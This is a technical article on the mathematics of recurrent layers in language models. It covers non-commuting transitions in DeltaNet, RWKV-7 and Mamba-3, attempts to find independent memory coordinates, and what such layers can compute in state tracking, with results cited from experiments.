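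The eigenvectors turn further from the channels when the erasure is larger relative to the gaps between the decay factors. In the RWKV-7 example with $w = (0.9, 0.6)$, reducing the learning rates from 0.5 to 0.05 reduces the turn from 30 degrees to less than 5. Keeping them at 0.5 but changing the second decay to 0.89 increases the turn to 44 degrees, almost as much as in DeltaNet. This follows from the formula for $x_i$, where an eigenvalue very close to $w_i$ makes the entry for channel $i$ dominate. If two decays are almost equal, an eigenvalue between them is close to both.

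The released RWKV-7 models have 64 channels per head, with all decay factors between 0.545 and 1. If the factors were evenly spaced, neighbors would be about 0.007 apart. A key spread evenly over the channels, with learning rates of 0.5, gives off-diagonal entries of about 0.008. Erasure would then be strong enough to blend channels with similar decay factors, so a typical eigenvector would involve several channels. Keys concentrated on a few channels would mix those channels strongly and leave most of the other axes almost unchanged.

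The per-channel decay also makes it tempting to read a channel's gate as the lifetime of its content. *Super Apriel* (2026), which describes a language model with KDA layers, states that some dimensions can keep facts for a long time while others update working memory quickly. The gates allow this, but they do not determine it. Consider one channel in a KDA head with 128 channels and a decay factor of 0.999. Decay alone would leave 90% of its content after 100 tokens. If each token also erased with full write strength along an independent random key, the average amount left in the channel would be

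$$\big(0.999 \times \tfrac{127}{128}\big)^{100} \approx 0.41 .$$

Trained keys are not random, so the true figure could be much higher or lower. A channel where the keys are usually close to zero keeps its content about as long as its gate indicates, while one where they are often large can lose it within a few tokens. The erasures also move content between channels, so the content of a slowly decaying channel after 100 tokens may have entered the memory through a quickly decaying one.

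## Whether another choice of coordinates can restore independent modes

In DeltaNet the rows of the state mix at nearly every token, and in RWKV-7 the eigenvectors align with neither the channels nor the keys. Other coordinates might still evolve independently. One could look for a different fixed basis, let the basis change with the text, or accept a weaker separation into blocks of several dimensions that don't mix with each other.

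### A fixed change of basis

Changing to the coordinates $Q^{-1}h_t$ replaces each transition $A$ by $Q^{-1}AQ$. The commutator of two transitions changes in the same way:

$$(Q^{-1}A_1Q)(Q^{-1}A_2Q) - (Q^{-1}A_2Q)(Q^{-1}A_1Q) = Q^{-1}(A_1A_2 - A_2A_1)\,Q .$$

If two transitions don't commute, their commutator is nonzero. A change of basis only multiplies it by invertible matrices, which can't make it zero, so the transitions don't commute in any basis. Diagonal matrices always commute, so no $Q$ makes both transitions diagonal, whether its entries are real or complex. Complex numbers help with Mamba-3's rotations because those have complex eigenvectors but no real ones. Each DeltaNet transition already has a full set of real eigenvectors, but two that don't commute have no full set in common.

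Small changes to the weights do not repair the disagreement either. Take two DeltaNet tokens with keys at 45 degrees and write strengths of ½. Their commutator has size 1/8, where the size of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. Suppose one adds matrices $E_1$ and $E_2$, of size at most $\epsilon$, so that the results commute. Writing $[X,Y]$ for $XY - YX$, this means

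$$0 = [A_1, A_2] + [A_1, E_2] + [E_1, A_2] + [E_1, E_2].$$

Each transition is $0.75\,I$ plus a matrix of size 0.25, and the multiple of the identity drops out of every commutator. The two middle terms therefore have size at most $0.5\,\epsilon$ each, and the last has size at most $2\epsilon^2$. Together these three terms must cancel a term of size 1/8, which requires $\epsilon$ to be at least 0.10, so at least one transition would have to change by a fifth of the size of its erasure term.

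Rochau sorts published layers by whether their transitions share an eigenbasis. The table gives a selection. S4, S5 and H3 are predecessors of Mamba.

| Transitions | Layers | Common eigenbasis |
|---|---|---|
| one constant matrix | S4, S5, RetNet | complex (for S4, only if the learned matrix is diagonalizable) |
| diagonal, with token-dependent entries | Mamba-1, Mamba-2, gated linear attention | real |
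| token-dependent rotations of fixed pairs | Mamba-3, HybridMamba | complex |
| one constant shift | the first of H3's two recurrences | none, because the matrix is defective |
| key-dependent erasure | DeltaNet, Gated DeltaNet, DeltaProduct, RWKV-7 | none for generic weights, because the transitions do not commute |

H3's shift moves every entry of the state by one place. It also lacks an eigenbasis, but an arbitrarily small change to its matrix would give it one. This fix doesn't work for the layers in the last row.

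One noncommuting pair is enough to put a layer in the last row, and Rochau shows that DeltaNet, Gated DeltaNet, DeltaProduct and RWKV-7 can each produce one. For DeltaNet, it is the pair above, with keys $(1,0,\dots)$ and $(1,1,0,\dots)/\sqrt2$. The same pair works for Gated DeltaNet with a constant decay factor, and for DeltaProduct if each token repeats one key in all $n_h$ of its steps, which gives an erasure of strength $1 - 2^{-n_h}$. In RWKV-7, a zero input to the decay gate gives every channel the same decay factor, about 0.74, and the rest of the argument is the same as for DeltaNet. Kimi Delta Attention and Gated DeltaNet-2 are not in Rochau's table, but both contain Gated DeltaNet as a special case, so the same pair puts them in the last row too.

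Rochau uses "generic" to mean that the exclusion survives small changes to the weights. The exclusion also holds in a stronger sense, since random weights give a layer without a common eigenbasis with probability one. Apart from the division by the key's length, which does not affect whether the commutator is zero, the commutator is an analytic function of the weights (a function that equals its power series). An analytic function that is nonzero somewhere is zero only on a set of volume zero.

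The degenerate exceptions are keys confined to one line or to mutually orthogonal lines, a state with a single entry, and write strengths of exactly zero. Rochau says the examples establish what the layers can do and do not describe every trained model. Training could push a head close to one of the exceptions, and whether it does has to be measured.

### Coordinates that move with the text

Now let the change of coordinates depend on the tokens read so far, which is called a moving frame. Let $P_t = A_t \cdots A_1$ be the transport product from the beginning of the text, with $P_0 = I$. If every transition is invertible, one can define $g_t = P_t^{-1} h_t$. Since $P_t = A_t P_{t-1}$, the recurrence becomes

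$$g_t = g_{t-1} + P_t^{-1} b_t, \qquad y_t = C_t P_t\, g_t .$$

The outputs are exactly as before, and the transition is now the identity. For DeltaNet's matrix-valued state the same step gives

$$G_t = G_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(P_t^{-1}k_t)\,v_t^{\top}, \qquad y_t = G_t^{\top}(P_t^{\top} q_t),$$

which is the purely additive memory of linear attention with altered keys and queries. Nothing decays in this memory and nothing mixes. All that the transitions did to old content now happens in the computation of the new keys and queries.

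So independent coordinates exist, but the key in those coordinates, $P_t^{-1}k_t$, depends on every token so far and on their order, whereas DeltaNet computes $k_t$ from only the current token and a few before it. Suppose two tokens with write strengths of ½ have the keys $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)/\sqrt2$. In this order, the first coordinate of $g$ corresponds to the direction $(0.375, -0.125)$ in the original state, and in the opposite order it corresponds to $(0.375, -0.25)$. The original vector $(1,0)$ has the moving coordinates $(3, 0.5)$ in the first case and $(3, 1)$ in the second.

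A label for such a coordinate is not very informative, because the number stored in it stays fixed until the next write, but its effect on the output passes through $P_t$ and so changes with each token. The coordinate therefore has different meanings in two texts that contain the same words in a different order. The construction also works for any sequence of invertible matrices, including random ones, so the existence of these coordinates is not evidence that a model's memory is organized in any particular way. The construction doesn't single out a basis either, because the transition becomes the identity and every direction is then a mode, as in Mamba-2.

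#### Erasures that no frame can invert

The inverse of a DeltaNet transition is

$$A_t^{-1} = I + \frac{\beta_t}{1-\beta_t}\,k_t k_t^{\top},$$

which grows without limit as the write strength approaches 1 and does not exist at 1, where the token erases everything along its key. In the equations that Liu and Gu give for Gated DeltaNet, both the decay factor and the write strength lie strictly between 0 and 1, so every transition is invertible on paper. In the bfloat16 number format, which is common in training, a sigmoid rounds to exactly 1 once its input exceeds about 6.2. In the variant of DeltaNet with write strengths up to 2, the value 1 is the middle of the range. RWKV-7's transition has the determinant

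$$\det A_t = \Big(\prod_i w_{t,i}\Big)\Big(1 - \sum_i \frac{a_{t,i}\,k_{t,i}^2}{w_{t,i}}\Big),$$

and the last bracket can be zero at ordinary settings of the gates.

A better choice of moving basis would not help with a complete erasure. Let the columns of $Q_{t-1}$ be the moving basis before token $t$. The new transition is diagonal only if $A_t$ sends each column of $Q_{t-1}$ to a multiple of the matching column of $Q_t$. The columns of $Q_t$ are linearly independent and $A_t$ loses exactly one dimension, so $A_t$ must send one column of $Q_{t-1}$ to zero. That column must point along $k_t$, the only direction $A_t$ erases. So the basis would have to contain the next token's key before the layer receives the token. Because the basis has only $N$ columns, it fails if the next token could fully erase along more than $N$ different lines.

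#### Inverses that grow with the text

Even when all the inverses exist, they soon become useless for computation. The determinant of $I - \beta_t k_t k_t^{\top}$ is $1-\beta_t$, so with write strengths of ½ the determinant of $P_t$ is $2^{-t}$. This equals the product of the $N$ singular values of $P_t$, the factors by which the matrix stretches $N$ orthogonal directions, so the smallest is at most $2^{-t/N}$. With 128 key channels, $P_t^{-1}$ therefore lengthens some vector at least 225-fold after 1,000 tokens and by more than $10^{23}$ after 10,000, whatever the keys are. The altered keys become enormous, the altered queries must cancel that growth, and rounding errors become larger than the result. Gated DeltaNet's decay factor need not make this worse, because the common scalar can stay in the recurrence while only the key-dependent part moves into the frame.

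In *SpectralShift*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured the singular values of such products in a trained Gated DeltaNet model without attention layers. They counted the directions that kept at least $1/e$ (about 37%) of their size between a planted sentence and the question about it. Over 6,535 tokens, only 18 heads had any such directions, 1,036 in total. Over 26,195 tokens, 15 heads had a total of 984. In all the other heads, inverting the product would amplify every direction.

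Their method also gives a more limited kind of moving coordinates, through the singular value decomposition $U \Sigma V^{\top}$ of a transport product. The decomposition pairs each input direction in $V$ with an output direction in $U$, and the pairs do not interact between one particular write and one particular read. Both sets of directions change for a different stretch of text, but they are still useful for measuring how much of a key lies in the input directions that survive. Liu and colleagues found that this share was 10% for the planted sentence's key, averaged over heads. After they rescaled the weights of the decay gate, the share was 15%, and the retrieval score in the 8K-token setting rose from 8.6 to 32.9. The rescaling also made more directions survive, so the key's better alignment with the surviving directions may not be what raised the score.

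#### What noncommutation does not prove

The moving frame also shows that noncommutation alone does not prove a difference in input-output behavior, as Rochau points out. If writes and reads may depend on the whole preceding text, a model with identity transitions can reproduce the outputs of any DeltaNet with invertible transitions. Its writes and reads then carry the dependence on order, because computing $P_t$ means multiplying the same noncommuting matrices. To prove a difference, one has to let the writes and reads depend only on a limited window of recent tokens, as they do in the actual layers.

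Mamba-3's implementation also uses a moving frame, but a much simpler one. The frame for each pair of coordinates is a rotation by the accumulated angle $\Theta_t = \phi_1 + \cdots + \phi_t$, so it depends on the text only through a sum. Because the decay stays in the recurrence, the frame can be inverted by rotating back. This preserves lengths and never requires inverting a transition, so the frame works even if a token clears the memory completely. The accumulated angle for each pair is enough to convert between the moving and fixed coordinates.

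Some numerical error remains even here. Rochau compared the gradients for the rotation angles in the official Mamba-3 code with a high-precision calculation and found that their relative error rose from 4.4% at 2,048 tokens to 26% at 32,768. No training instability in Rochau's experiments was traceable to this error.

### Blocks instead of single directions

If single directions cannot be independent, perhaps groups of them can. Suppose that content in a subspace $W$ of the key space stays in $W$ under every DeltaNet update with a nonzero write strength. For a vector $w$ in $W$,

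$$A_t w = w - \beta_t\,(k_t \cdot w)\,k_t .$$

Both $w$ and $A_t w$ lie in $W$, so their difference $\beta_t (k_t \cdot w)\,k_t$ does too. If $k_t \cdot w$ is nonzero for some $w$ in $W$, then the key $k_t$ lies in $W$. Otherwise, the key is orthogonal to $W$. Conversely, if each key either lies in a subspace or is orthogonal to it, every update maps that subspace into itself.

Two keys are linked if their overlap is nonzero. A key linked to one in $W$ can't be orthogonal to $W$, so it also lies in $W$. Therefore $W$ either contains every key in a connected group or is orthogonal to all of them. If all the keys form one connected group and span the key space, $W$ is either the whole space or $\{0\}$. If they fall into several mutually orthogonal groups, the span of each group is an independent block. The same argument holds if $W$ may contain complex vectors.

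A three-dimensional example shows the possible outcomes. The keys $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$ are mutually orthogonal, so a DeltaNet that used only these would have three separate modes. Adding the key $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ links the first two modes into a two-dimensional block, while the third stays separate. If the added key is $(1,1,1)/\sqrt3$ instead, it overlaps all three original keys, and no part of the state stays independent. For example, a full-strength erasure along this key turns $(1,0,0)$ into $(0.67, -0.33, -0.33)$.

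Blocks are thus as fragile as modes, because one token whose key overlaps two groups merges them, and an arbitrarily small change to a key can create such an overlap. Gated DeltaNet has the same blocks as DeltaNet, since a scalar decay preserves every subspace. In DeltaProduct, a subspace again survives if, for each of a token's keys, it either contains the key or is orthogonal to it, but other subspaces may survive too. For instance, two full reflections with orthogonal keys rotate the plane spanned by those keys by 180 degrees, which preserves every line through the origin in that plane.

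Per-channel decay makes the condition stricter. Suppose two RWKV-7 tokens have the same key and learning rates, but their decay factors differ by a different amount in every channel. If both transitions map a subspace into itself, so does the difference of the two matrices. This difference is diagonal with distinct entries, so the subspace must be spanned by channel axes. Every token's decay then maps the subspace into itself, so every token's erasure term must do so too. With positive learning rates, this requires each key to be zero either in all of the subspace's channels or in all the others. An RWKV-7 head can therefore split only into groups of channels, with every key confined to one group, whereas the blocks in DeltaNet could lie in any orientation.

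### How close trained models come

A trained network probably won't have exact modes or blocks, but approximate ones might be good enough for interpretation. There is some theory for symmetric matrices, which applies to DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet because their transitions are symmetric, but not to RWKV-7. According to *Almost-commuting matrices are almost jointly diagonalizable* (2013), two symmetric matrices with a small commutator are both nearly diagonal in some common orthogonal basis. *Making Laplacians commute* (2013) states the converse and suggests changing the matrices as little as possible until they commute. *Vector-wise Joint Diagonalization of Almost Commuting Matrices* (2022) compares algorithms for finding the common basis on pairs of commuting matrices with added noise.

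These results concern pairs, and a language model produces a new transition at every token. The difference is large. With 128 key channels, any two transitions with unrelated keys nearly commute, and one can choose a basis that suits these two, but the next pair needs another. To see how well a single basis serves all tokens, let $q_1, \dots, q_N$ be an orthonormal basis. The share of the squared entries of $k k^{\top}$ that falls on the diagonal in this basis is

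$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} (q_i \cdot k)^4 .$$

The share of the erasure that falls on the diagonal is 1 if the key lies along a basis vector and $1/m$ if the key is spread evenly over $m$ of them. For random keys, this share averages $3/(N+2)$ in every basis, or 2.3% with 128 channels. Almost all of the erasure would then remain off the diagonal, even though every pair of transitions nearly commutes. A fixed basis would be a useful approximation only if the trained keys clustered around a set of orthogonal lines.

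Nobody appears to have published this test, or any other form of approximate joint diagonalization, for the transitions of a trained DeltaNet or RWKV-7. The most relevant measurements available are indirect and come from *One Token, Many Lessons* (Song and Chen, 2026). Song and Chen trained KDA and Gated DeltaNet-2 models with 340 million parameters and 64 key channels per head, and estimated that the keys effectively vary over about 12 to 16 dimensions. For keys of length one, this implies a typical (root-mean-square) overlap of at least 0.24 to 0.28, about twice the 0.125 of random directions in 64 dimensions. Unrelated tokens in these models therefore interfere more than they would with random keys. If the keys were spread evenly over 16 dimensions, the best basis would still leave about 83% of an average erasure off the diagonal.

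Song and Chen also compared the keys and values of neighboring tokens in three layers. Their measure takes the larger of the two relative distances, so orthogonal keys would always give at least 1.41. The averages were between 1.08 and 1.27 for KDA and between 1.00 and 1.17 for Gated DeltaNet-2, so many neighboring keys overlap. Keys at distance 1.27 have an overlap of 0.19, and keys at distance 1.00 have an overlap of 0.5. But we can't tell from these averages how far the transitions are from commuting, because a mixture of nearly identical and nearly orthogonal keys could produce the same figures, and its transitions would almost commute.

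How a model prepares its keys also matters. When Song and Chen replaced the short convolution before the recurrence with a small attention window over the same four tokens, the average for neighboring tokens in KDA's last layer fell from 1.24 to 0.69.

Song and Chen also tested stored content directly by measuring how each token's write changed the error in recalling the association written by the token before it. In the last layer, the write reduced the error in only 30.5% of cases for KDA and 26.2% for Gated DeltaNet-2. In the middle layer, the figures were 51.2% and 38.7%, but the median change in error was at most about 1% of the size of the stored value. How much damage accumulates over hundreds of tokens is unknown.

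Measurements of the state itself are harder to interpret. *On State Reduction in Linear Attention* (2026) found that heads in a DeltaNet with 370 million parameters and 128 key channels used from 1% to 16% of their available rank. The average was 5.3%, or about seven dimensions. *WriteSAE* (2026) describes a single DeltaNet head in which one direction accounted for 97.8% of the state's variance.

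If the keys of such a head all lay close to one line, the head would be near one of the degenerate exceptions, and its transitions would nearly share their eigenvectors. Varied keys with a common component could also produce the same state, because many writes would add up along that component while their other components partly canceled. A fixed basis would nearly work only in the first case, and we would have to examine the keys to distinguish the two.

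## What non-commuting transitions compute that commuting ones cannot

Moving eigenvectors make a memory harder to read, but they also let a layer rearrange what it has stored. Suppose objects 1, 2 and 3 lie in that order in three places, and a text describes a series of swaps. Swapping the contents of the first two places and then the last two gives the order (2, 3, 1), while swapping the last two first gives (3, 1, 2). Tasks like this, which require following a situation through a series of updates, are called *state tracking*.

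If a column of the state holds (1, 2, 3), each exchange is a multiplication by a matrix:

$$P_{12} = \begin{pmatrix} 0&1&0\\1&0&0\\0&0&1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P_{23} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0\\0&0&1\\0&1&0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P_{23}P_{12} \neq P_{12}P_{23}.$$

Commuting transitions cannot have this effect because their transport product depends on which tokens occurred and how often, but not on the order of the tokens. Both texts would therefore turn the initial (1, 2, 3) into the same column.

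### How order can still affect a commuting layer

The output of a layer with commuting transitions still depends on token order in other ways. As in the Mamba example with two step sizes, a write passes only through the transitions that come after it, so the order determines how much of the write remains. The read vector depends on the latest token, and a short convolution makes each transition also depend on the tokens just before it.

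Writes alone do not make an exact tracker, however. Suppose a single layer without a convolution represents each arrangement of the objects by one fixed vector, and each token moves these vectors among themselves. Their average $m$ stays in place, because the updates only reorder the vectors that go into it. Measured from $m$, the update is

$$h_t - m = A_t\,(h_{t-1} - m),$$

so the write has dropped out. If the transitions commute, the rearrangements commute too, and exchanges of three objects do not. Terzić and colleagues likewise conclude, under an assumption about how a layer represents the task, that one diagonal layer can follow only commutative systems. The argument does not exclude a layer that represents one arrangement by different vectors after different texts, and such a layer may work up to some length.

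A second layer changes the situation because its transitions can depend on what the first has computed. Any arrangement of three objects amounts to a number $n$ from 0 to 2, which says how far the objects have moved around in a circle, and a sign $\epsilon$, which records whether the number of exchanges so far is even or odd. If the next token contributes a shift $m$ and a sign $\delta$, the new values are

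$$n' = n + \epsilon\, m \ (\text{modulo } 3), \qquad \epsilon' = \epsilon\,\delta .$$

The first layer can keep $\epsilon$, and the second can add $m$ or $-m$ depending on $\epsilon$. Each layer's transitions commute, but the order of the inputs affects the result because the second layer uses the first layer's output.

### Parity and modular counting

The simplest state-tracking task is *parity*, deciding whether the number of ones in a string of zeros and ones is odd. The order of the digits is irrelevant, yet Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 cannot solve it for strings of unlimited length. Grazzi and colleagues give a solution with a single number as the state. A zero leaves the number alone and a one applies

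$$h_t = -h_{t-1} + 1 ,$$

so the state alternates between 0 and 1. The factor $-1$ is essential. With a positive factor, a long run of ones makes the state either converge in one direction or grow, and once its changes are smaller than the number format can represent, or the number overflows, odd and even look the same. One could also add up the ones and take the remainder at the end, but the sum needs more and more bits.

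Their first theorem extends this from diagonal layers to all linear ones. With finite precision, a model with finitely many layers can solve parity for all lengths only if at least one layer has a transition with an eigenvalue that is negative or not real. DeltaNet with write strengths of at most 1 fails this condition, although its transitions do not commute.

Counting modulo 3 requires three states, but when the same token repeats, a layer whose transition has only real eigenvalues eventually alternates between at most two. Grazzi and colleagues prove that for any modulus that is not a power of two, some product of transitions must have a complex eigenvalue. Mamba-3's rotations meet this condition directly, for example by turning the state 120 degrees for each token to be counted. A single DeltaNet transition is symmetric, so it has only real eigenvalues. But in a stack of two layers, the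 first can track parity and make the second alternate between two reflections, whose product is a rotation.

The rotations in Liang and Song's comparison had to depend on the token. The table gives accuracy in percent, scaled so that 0 corresponds to guessing, so models with low values learned almost nothing.

| Model | Parity | Counting modulo 3 | Arithmetic without brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 | 3.91 | 0.04 | 36.76 |
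| Mamba-3 without rotation | 3.03 | 0.78 | 48.95 |
| Mamba-3 with a fixed rotation | 4.05 | 0.85 | 25.49 |
| Mamba-3 with learned, token-dependent rotation | 100.0 | 95.26 | 95.68 |

A fixed rotation turns the state by the same angle for a zero as for a one, so it does not help count ones. Liang and Song also trained a variant that coupled pairs of coordinates without letting them oscillate. It reached 81.60 on arithmetic but only 3.27 on parity, so coupling does not replace oscillation.

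Grazzi and colleagues made the corresponding change to Mamba's real decay factors by mapping each factor $s$ to $2s-1$, which extends their range from between 0 and 1 to between $-1$ and 1. After training on strings of up to 40 digits, the best of three runs on parity improved from chance to a perfect score on strings of 40 to 256 digits. Doubling DeltaNet's write strength produced the same improvement. On modular arithmetic without brackets, where a perfect score is 1, these changes raised Mamba's score from 0.095 to 0.241 and DeltaNet's from 0.314 to 0.971.

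### Erasure alone cannot rearrange content

DeltaNet's failure at parity shows that noncommutation is not enough. To exchange two stored values a layer has to change the state without losing any of it, and a DeltaNet token does this only at the upper end of the extended range. For any state column $v$ and a key $k$ of length one,

$$\lVert (I - \beta k k^{\top})\,v \rVert^2 = \lVert v \rVert^2 - \beta(2-\beta)\,(k\cdot v)^2 .$$

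The loss is zero if the column has no component along the key, in which case the token leaves the column unchanged. Otherwise, the loss is zero only when $\beta = 0$, which also leaves the column unchanged, or $\beta = 2$, which reflects it. With write strengths of at most 1, every change removes content, and later tokens can restore it only by writing it again.

Grazzi and colleagues prove that if every factor has eigenvalues above $-1$ and at most 1, each eigenvalue of any product is either exactly 1 or smaller than 1 in absolute value. The product therefore cannot be a reflection or a rotation, however many factors it has. The three erasures at 60-degree intervals that reverse a vector's sign do not contradict this, because they also shrink the vector to an eighth of its length.

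A write strength close to 2 is not quite enough either. At 1.9, each exchange multiplies the difference between the two stored values by $-0.9$, so after 50 exchanges of the same pair, about half a percent of the difference remains.

### Exchanges as reflections

A write strength of exactly 2 gives the matrices from the beginning of this section. With the key $k = (1,-1,0)/\sqrt2$,

$$I - 2kk^{\top} = P_{12},$$

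and $(0,1,-1)/\sqrt2$ gives $P_{23}$. The two keys have an overlap of $-\tfrac12$, so the matrices do not commute, and their product turns a plane of the state by 120 degrees. Three repetitions of the pair restore the original order.

A permutation that moves $k$ objects can be written as at most $k-1$ swaps, each of which is a reflection. Grazzi and colleagues conclude that one layer can track any system with finitely many states in which every input permutes the states, provided each token can apply enough reflections. By stacking layers, they extend this result to every regular language, meaning any set of strings that a machine with finitely many states can recognize. The general construction may need a number of layers exponential in the number of states.

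The following table sets out what a single layer needs.

| Task | Does the order of inputs matter? | Sufficient transition for one layer |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | no | a factor of $-1$ |
| Counting modulo 3 | no | a rotation by 120 degrees |
| Exchanges of two out of $n$ objects | yes, if $n \ge 3$ | one reflection per token |
| Arbitrary permutations of $n$ objects | yes, if $n \ge 3$ | up to $n-1$ reflections per token |

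Peng and colleagues use the same matrix for RWKV-7. They put a constant $c$ in front of the erasure term, set the decay factors and learning rates to 1, and choose the removal key $k = (e_i - e_j)/\sqrt2$, where $e_i$ is the axis of channel $i$. The transition becomes $I - c\,kk^{\top}$, which exchanges channels $i$ and $j$ when $c = 2$.

Their released language models use $c = 1$, however. The same settings then replace both values by their average, and the layer can no longer tell them apart. Lowering the decay factors of the two channels to their minimum of 0.545 does better. On those channels the transition is

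$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.045 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.045 \end{pmatrix},$$

which exchanges the values but roughly halves them. After ten exchanges of the same pair less than 0.3% of them remains. The theorem therefore describes what the architecture can do with a different constant, and it does not establish that the released models can follow a long series of exchanges.

### What the complexity results assume

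Two layers with commuting transitions can together track the permutations of three objects, because that group splits into a sequence of commuting steps. Groups that split this way are called *solvable*. The permutation groups of four or fewer objects are all solvable, but the group for five objects, $S_5$, is not.

*Non-Commutative State Tracking with Input-Dependent Low-Rank Updates in Mamba-3* (Fujii and Yamakita, 2026) summarizes the relevant results from complexity theory. Composing a sequence of elements from a non-solvable group, such as the permutations of five objects, is among the hardest problems in NC¹, the class of problems that circuits can solve with depth proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. Merrill and colleagues showed that fixed-depth transformers and the diagonal recurrent models they analyzed belong to the class TC⁰, whose circuits have constant depth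 but may use majority-vote gates. If the two classes differ, none of these models can correctly compose permutations of five objects for sequences of every length.

Most researchers expect the classes to differ, but nobody has proved it. The result also assumes that the bits per stored number grow at most logarithmically with the text's length, and it concerns exact answers for unlimited lengths, so a diagonal model with enough layers may still track permutations well over any particular length. Grazzi and colleagues' theorems on parity and counting don't rely on an unproven conjecture, but they assume finite precision.

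### Experiments with permutation groups

Terzić and colleagues trained single layers on sequences of up to 40 inputs and averaged their accuracy over lengths up to 500. A diagonal layer with complex entries reached 99.3% on parity in its best run. Its best result was 32.6% on the symmetries of a square, a noncommutative group with only eight elements, and 8.3% on the 60 even permutations of five objects. A layer that chose among unrestricted, dense matrices reached 99.9% and 100% on those two tasks. The diagonal layer could fit a noncommutative task at the training lengths but failed on longer sequences.

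Grazzi and colleagues' test on $S_5$ helps separate the effect of noncommutation from that of eigenvalue range. The models were trained on sequences of length 32. When the inputs were only swaps of two elements, a single DeltaNet layer with write strengths up to 2 learned the task fully. Five layers with write strengths up to 1 got only slightly beyond the training length, and Mamba did poorly with either eigenvalue range. When the inputs were arbitrary permutations, every model failed before length 30. Spelling out each permutation over four tokens helped because the layer could then apply one reflection per token, and five DeltaNet layers handled about 50 permutations.

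DeltaProduct applies several reflections per token instead. Siems and colleagues trained it on sequences of up to 128 permutations and tested it on up to 512. With one layer, three objects required two reflections per token and five objects required four, as the theory predicts. When the eigenvalues were restricted to between 0 and 1, the models failed even at the training length, regardless of the number of steps per token. Adding layers worked less well than adding reflections. Siems and colleagues prove that two DeltaNet layers can solve the task with three objects, but the trained models needed three layers.

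Two reflections were enough for permutations of four objects, although three would be expected. The 24 permutations correspond to the 24 rotations of a cube, which permute its four diagonals, and any rotation in three dimensions can be made from two reflections. The trained model appears to use this solution. In one head, both write strengths were close to 2 for all 24 permutations, and three dimensions accounted for over 95% of the variance of the keys.

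Fujii and Yamakita changed Mamba-3 itself, which makes for a more direct comparison. They added a term to the transition inside each head,

$$A_t = d_t I - \beta_t k_t k_t^{\top}, \qquad 0 < \beta_t < 2,$$

and kept the rest of the layer. The commutator is the same as DeltaNet's, because the multiple of the identity drops out. The models learned to follow exchanges of neighboring objects among five, on sequences of up to 64. The table gives the average accuracy at the last position over three runs, in percent. Guessing would give about 1.7, since the number of exchanges already rules out half of the 120 arrangements.

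| Model | Addition modulo 5, length 64 | Exchanges, length 64 | Exchanges, length 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-3, one block | 99.93 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Mamba-3, four blocks | 100.00 | 52.86 | 2.28 |
| Mamba-3 with the added term, one block | 100.00 | 100.00 | 99.61 |
| Gated DeltaNet, write strengths up to 2 | 84.44 | 100.00 | 100.00 |

Plain Mamba-3 does well on the task where order is irrelevant and fails on the one where order matters, while Gated DeltaNet tends to do the reverse. Four blocks solve about half of the sequences at the training length but do not generalize to twice that length, as expected of an approximate solution. One reflection per token was enough here because the inputs were only swaps, whereas DeltaProduct needed four in its harder test.

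The same paper also trains models on a shell game, in which a ball lies under one of five cups and the input is a series of cup positions. After training on up to 16 swaps at irregular intervals, the extended Mamba-3 identified the right cup 87.83% of the time after 128 swaps, compared with 21.81% for DeltaProduct and 23.70% for Gated DeltaNet. Guessing gives 20%. One of the three Gated DeltaNet runs never learned the task, and the models differed in size and settings, so the comparison between architectures is less certain than the comparison with plain Mamba-3. Removing the rotations from the extended Mamba-3 raised its accuracy to 95.74%, which suggests that the reflections tracked the ball.

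A drawback of the added term is that it can make the content along the key grow, which Gated DeltaNet's transition cannot do. The term is subtracted from the decay instead of multiplying it, so the eigenvalue along the key is $d_t - \beta_t$. With $d_t = 0.5$ and $\beta_t = 1.9$, the eigenvalue is $-1.4$, which is larger than 1 in magnitude.

### State tracking in code

Most of these experiments gave the models the correct arrangement after every step during training, which ordinary text rarely does. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) turned the task into transcripts of Python sessions, in which commands permute the values of five variables and an occasional print statement reveals part of the result. The models, with 280 million parameters each, learned by predicting the next token.

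Training used up to 64 commands, with a print at least every eight. In tests with 128 commands and a print every 16, only DeltaNet with write strengths up to 2 tracked the variables reliably across five runs. A transformer and DeltaNet with the standard range of write strengths did not. A pretrained transformer, Qwen3-0.6B, could learn simple exchanges from transcripts that showed the variables after every command, but its accuracy fell as the prints became rarer.

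Siems and colleagues then looked for the part of the successful model that tracked the variables. Many heads used write strengths above 1, but only one, in layer 12, consistently used strengths of about 2, and its keys occupied far fewer dimensions than those of any other head. Scaling down this head's write strengths sharply reduced the accuracy of the predicted variables, while doing the same to any other head in the layer made no difference. This is good evidence that the model uses the reflections, because the scaling left the rest of the head in place.

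Real programs are harder to track because it is often unclear what a command did. Suppose a program swaps the second and third of three variables with probability ½, then prints the second. If the second still has its old value, the third must too. A linear update that keeps a table of probabilities has only ½ in the entry for that outcome. Restoring it to 1 would require dividing by the remaining total, which is not a linear operation. Without that division, the entry falls to 1/1024 after ten such rounds. Siems and colleagues consider this strong evidence, though not a proof, that linear recurrent layers are unsuited to tracking under uncertainty.

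### Errors that no linear update removes

Even when every step is visible, a linear tracker has a weakness that noncommutation does not cure. Chung, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics*, consider a sequence of tokens that returns every arrangement to itself, such as the same exchange done twice. Let $c_g$ be the vector that represents arrangement $g$, and let the whole sequence act on the state as $h \mapsto A h + b$. Since it returns both $c_g$ and $c_{g'}$ to themselves,

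$$A\,(c_g - c_{g'}) = c_g - c_{g'} .$$

$A$ therefore leaves every difference between arrangements unchanged, so an error in the direction of one of these differences is as large after the sequence as before it. If the layer shrank the error, it would also shrink the distinctions it has to preserve. Small errors from imperfect weights accumulate until the arrangements can no longer be told apart. A recurrent network with a nonlinear update can avoid this by pulling the state back toward the nearest $c_g$.

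Chung and colleagues trained models on sequences of up to 60 inputs. The table gives the greatest tested length, up to 1,000, at which accuracy was still at least 90%, first for one layer and then for two. A dash means training did not succeed.

| Layer | Parity | Counting modulo 6 | Permutations of three objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | – / 60 | – / 60 | – / – |
| Mamba-3 | 200 / 300 | 100 / 100 | – / 60 |
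| Mamba with signed decay | 1000 / 1000 | 100 / 200 | 100 / 200 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 1000 / 1000 | – / 100 | – / 200 |
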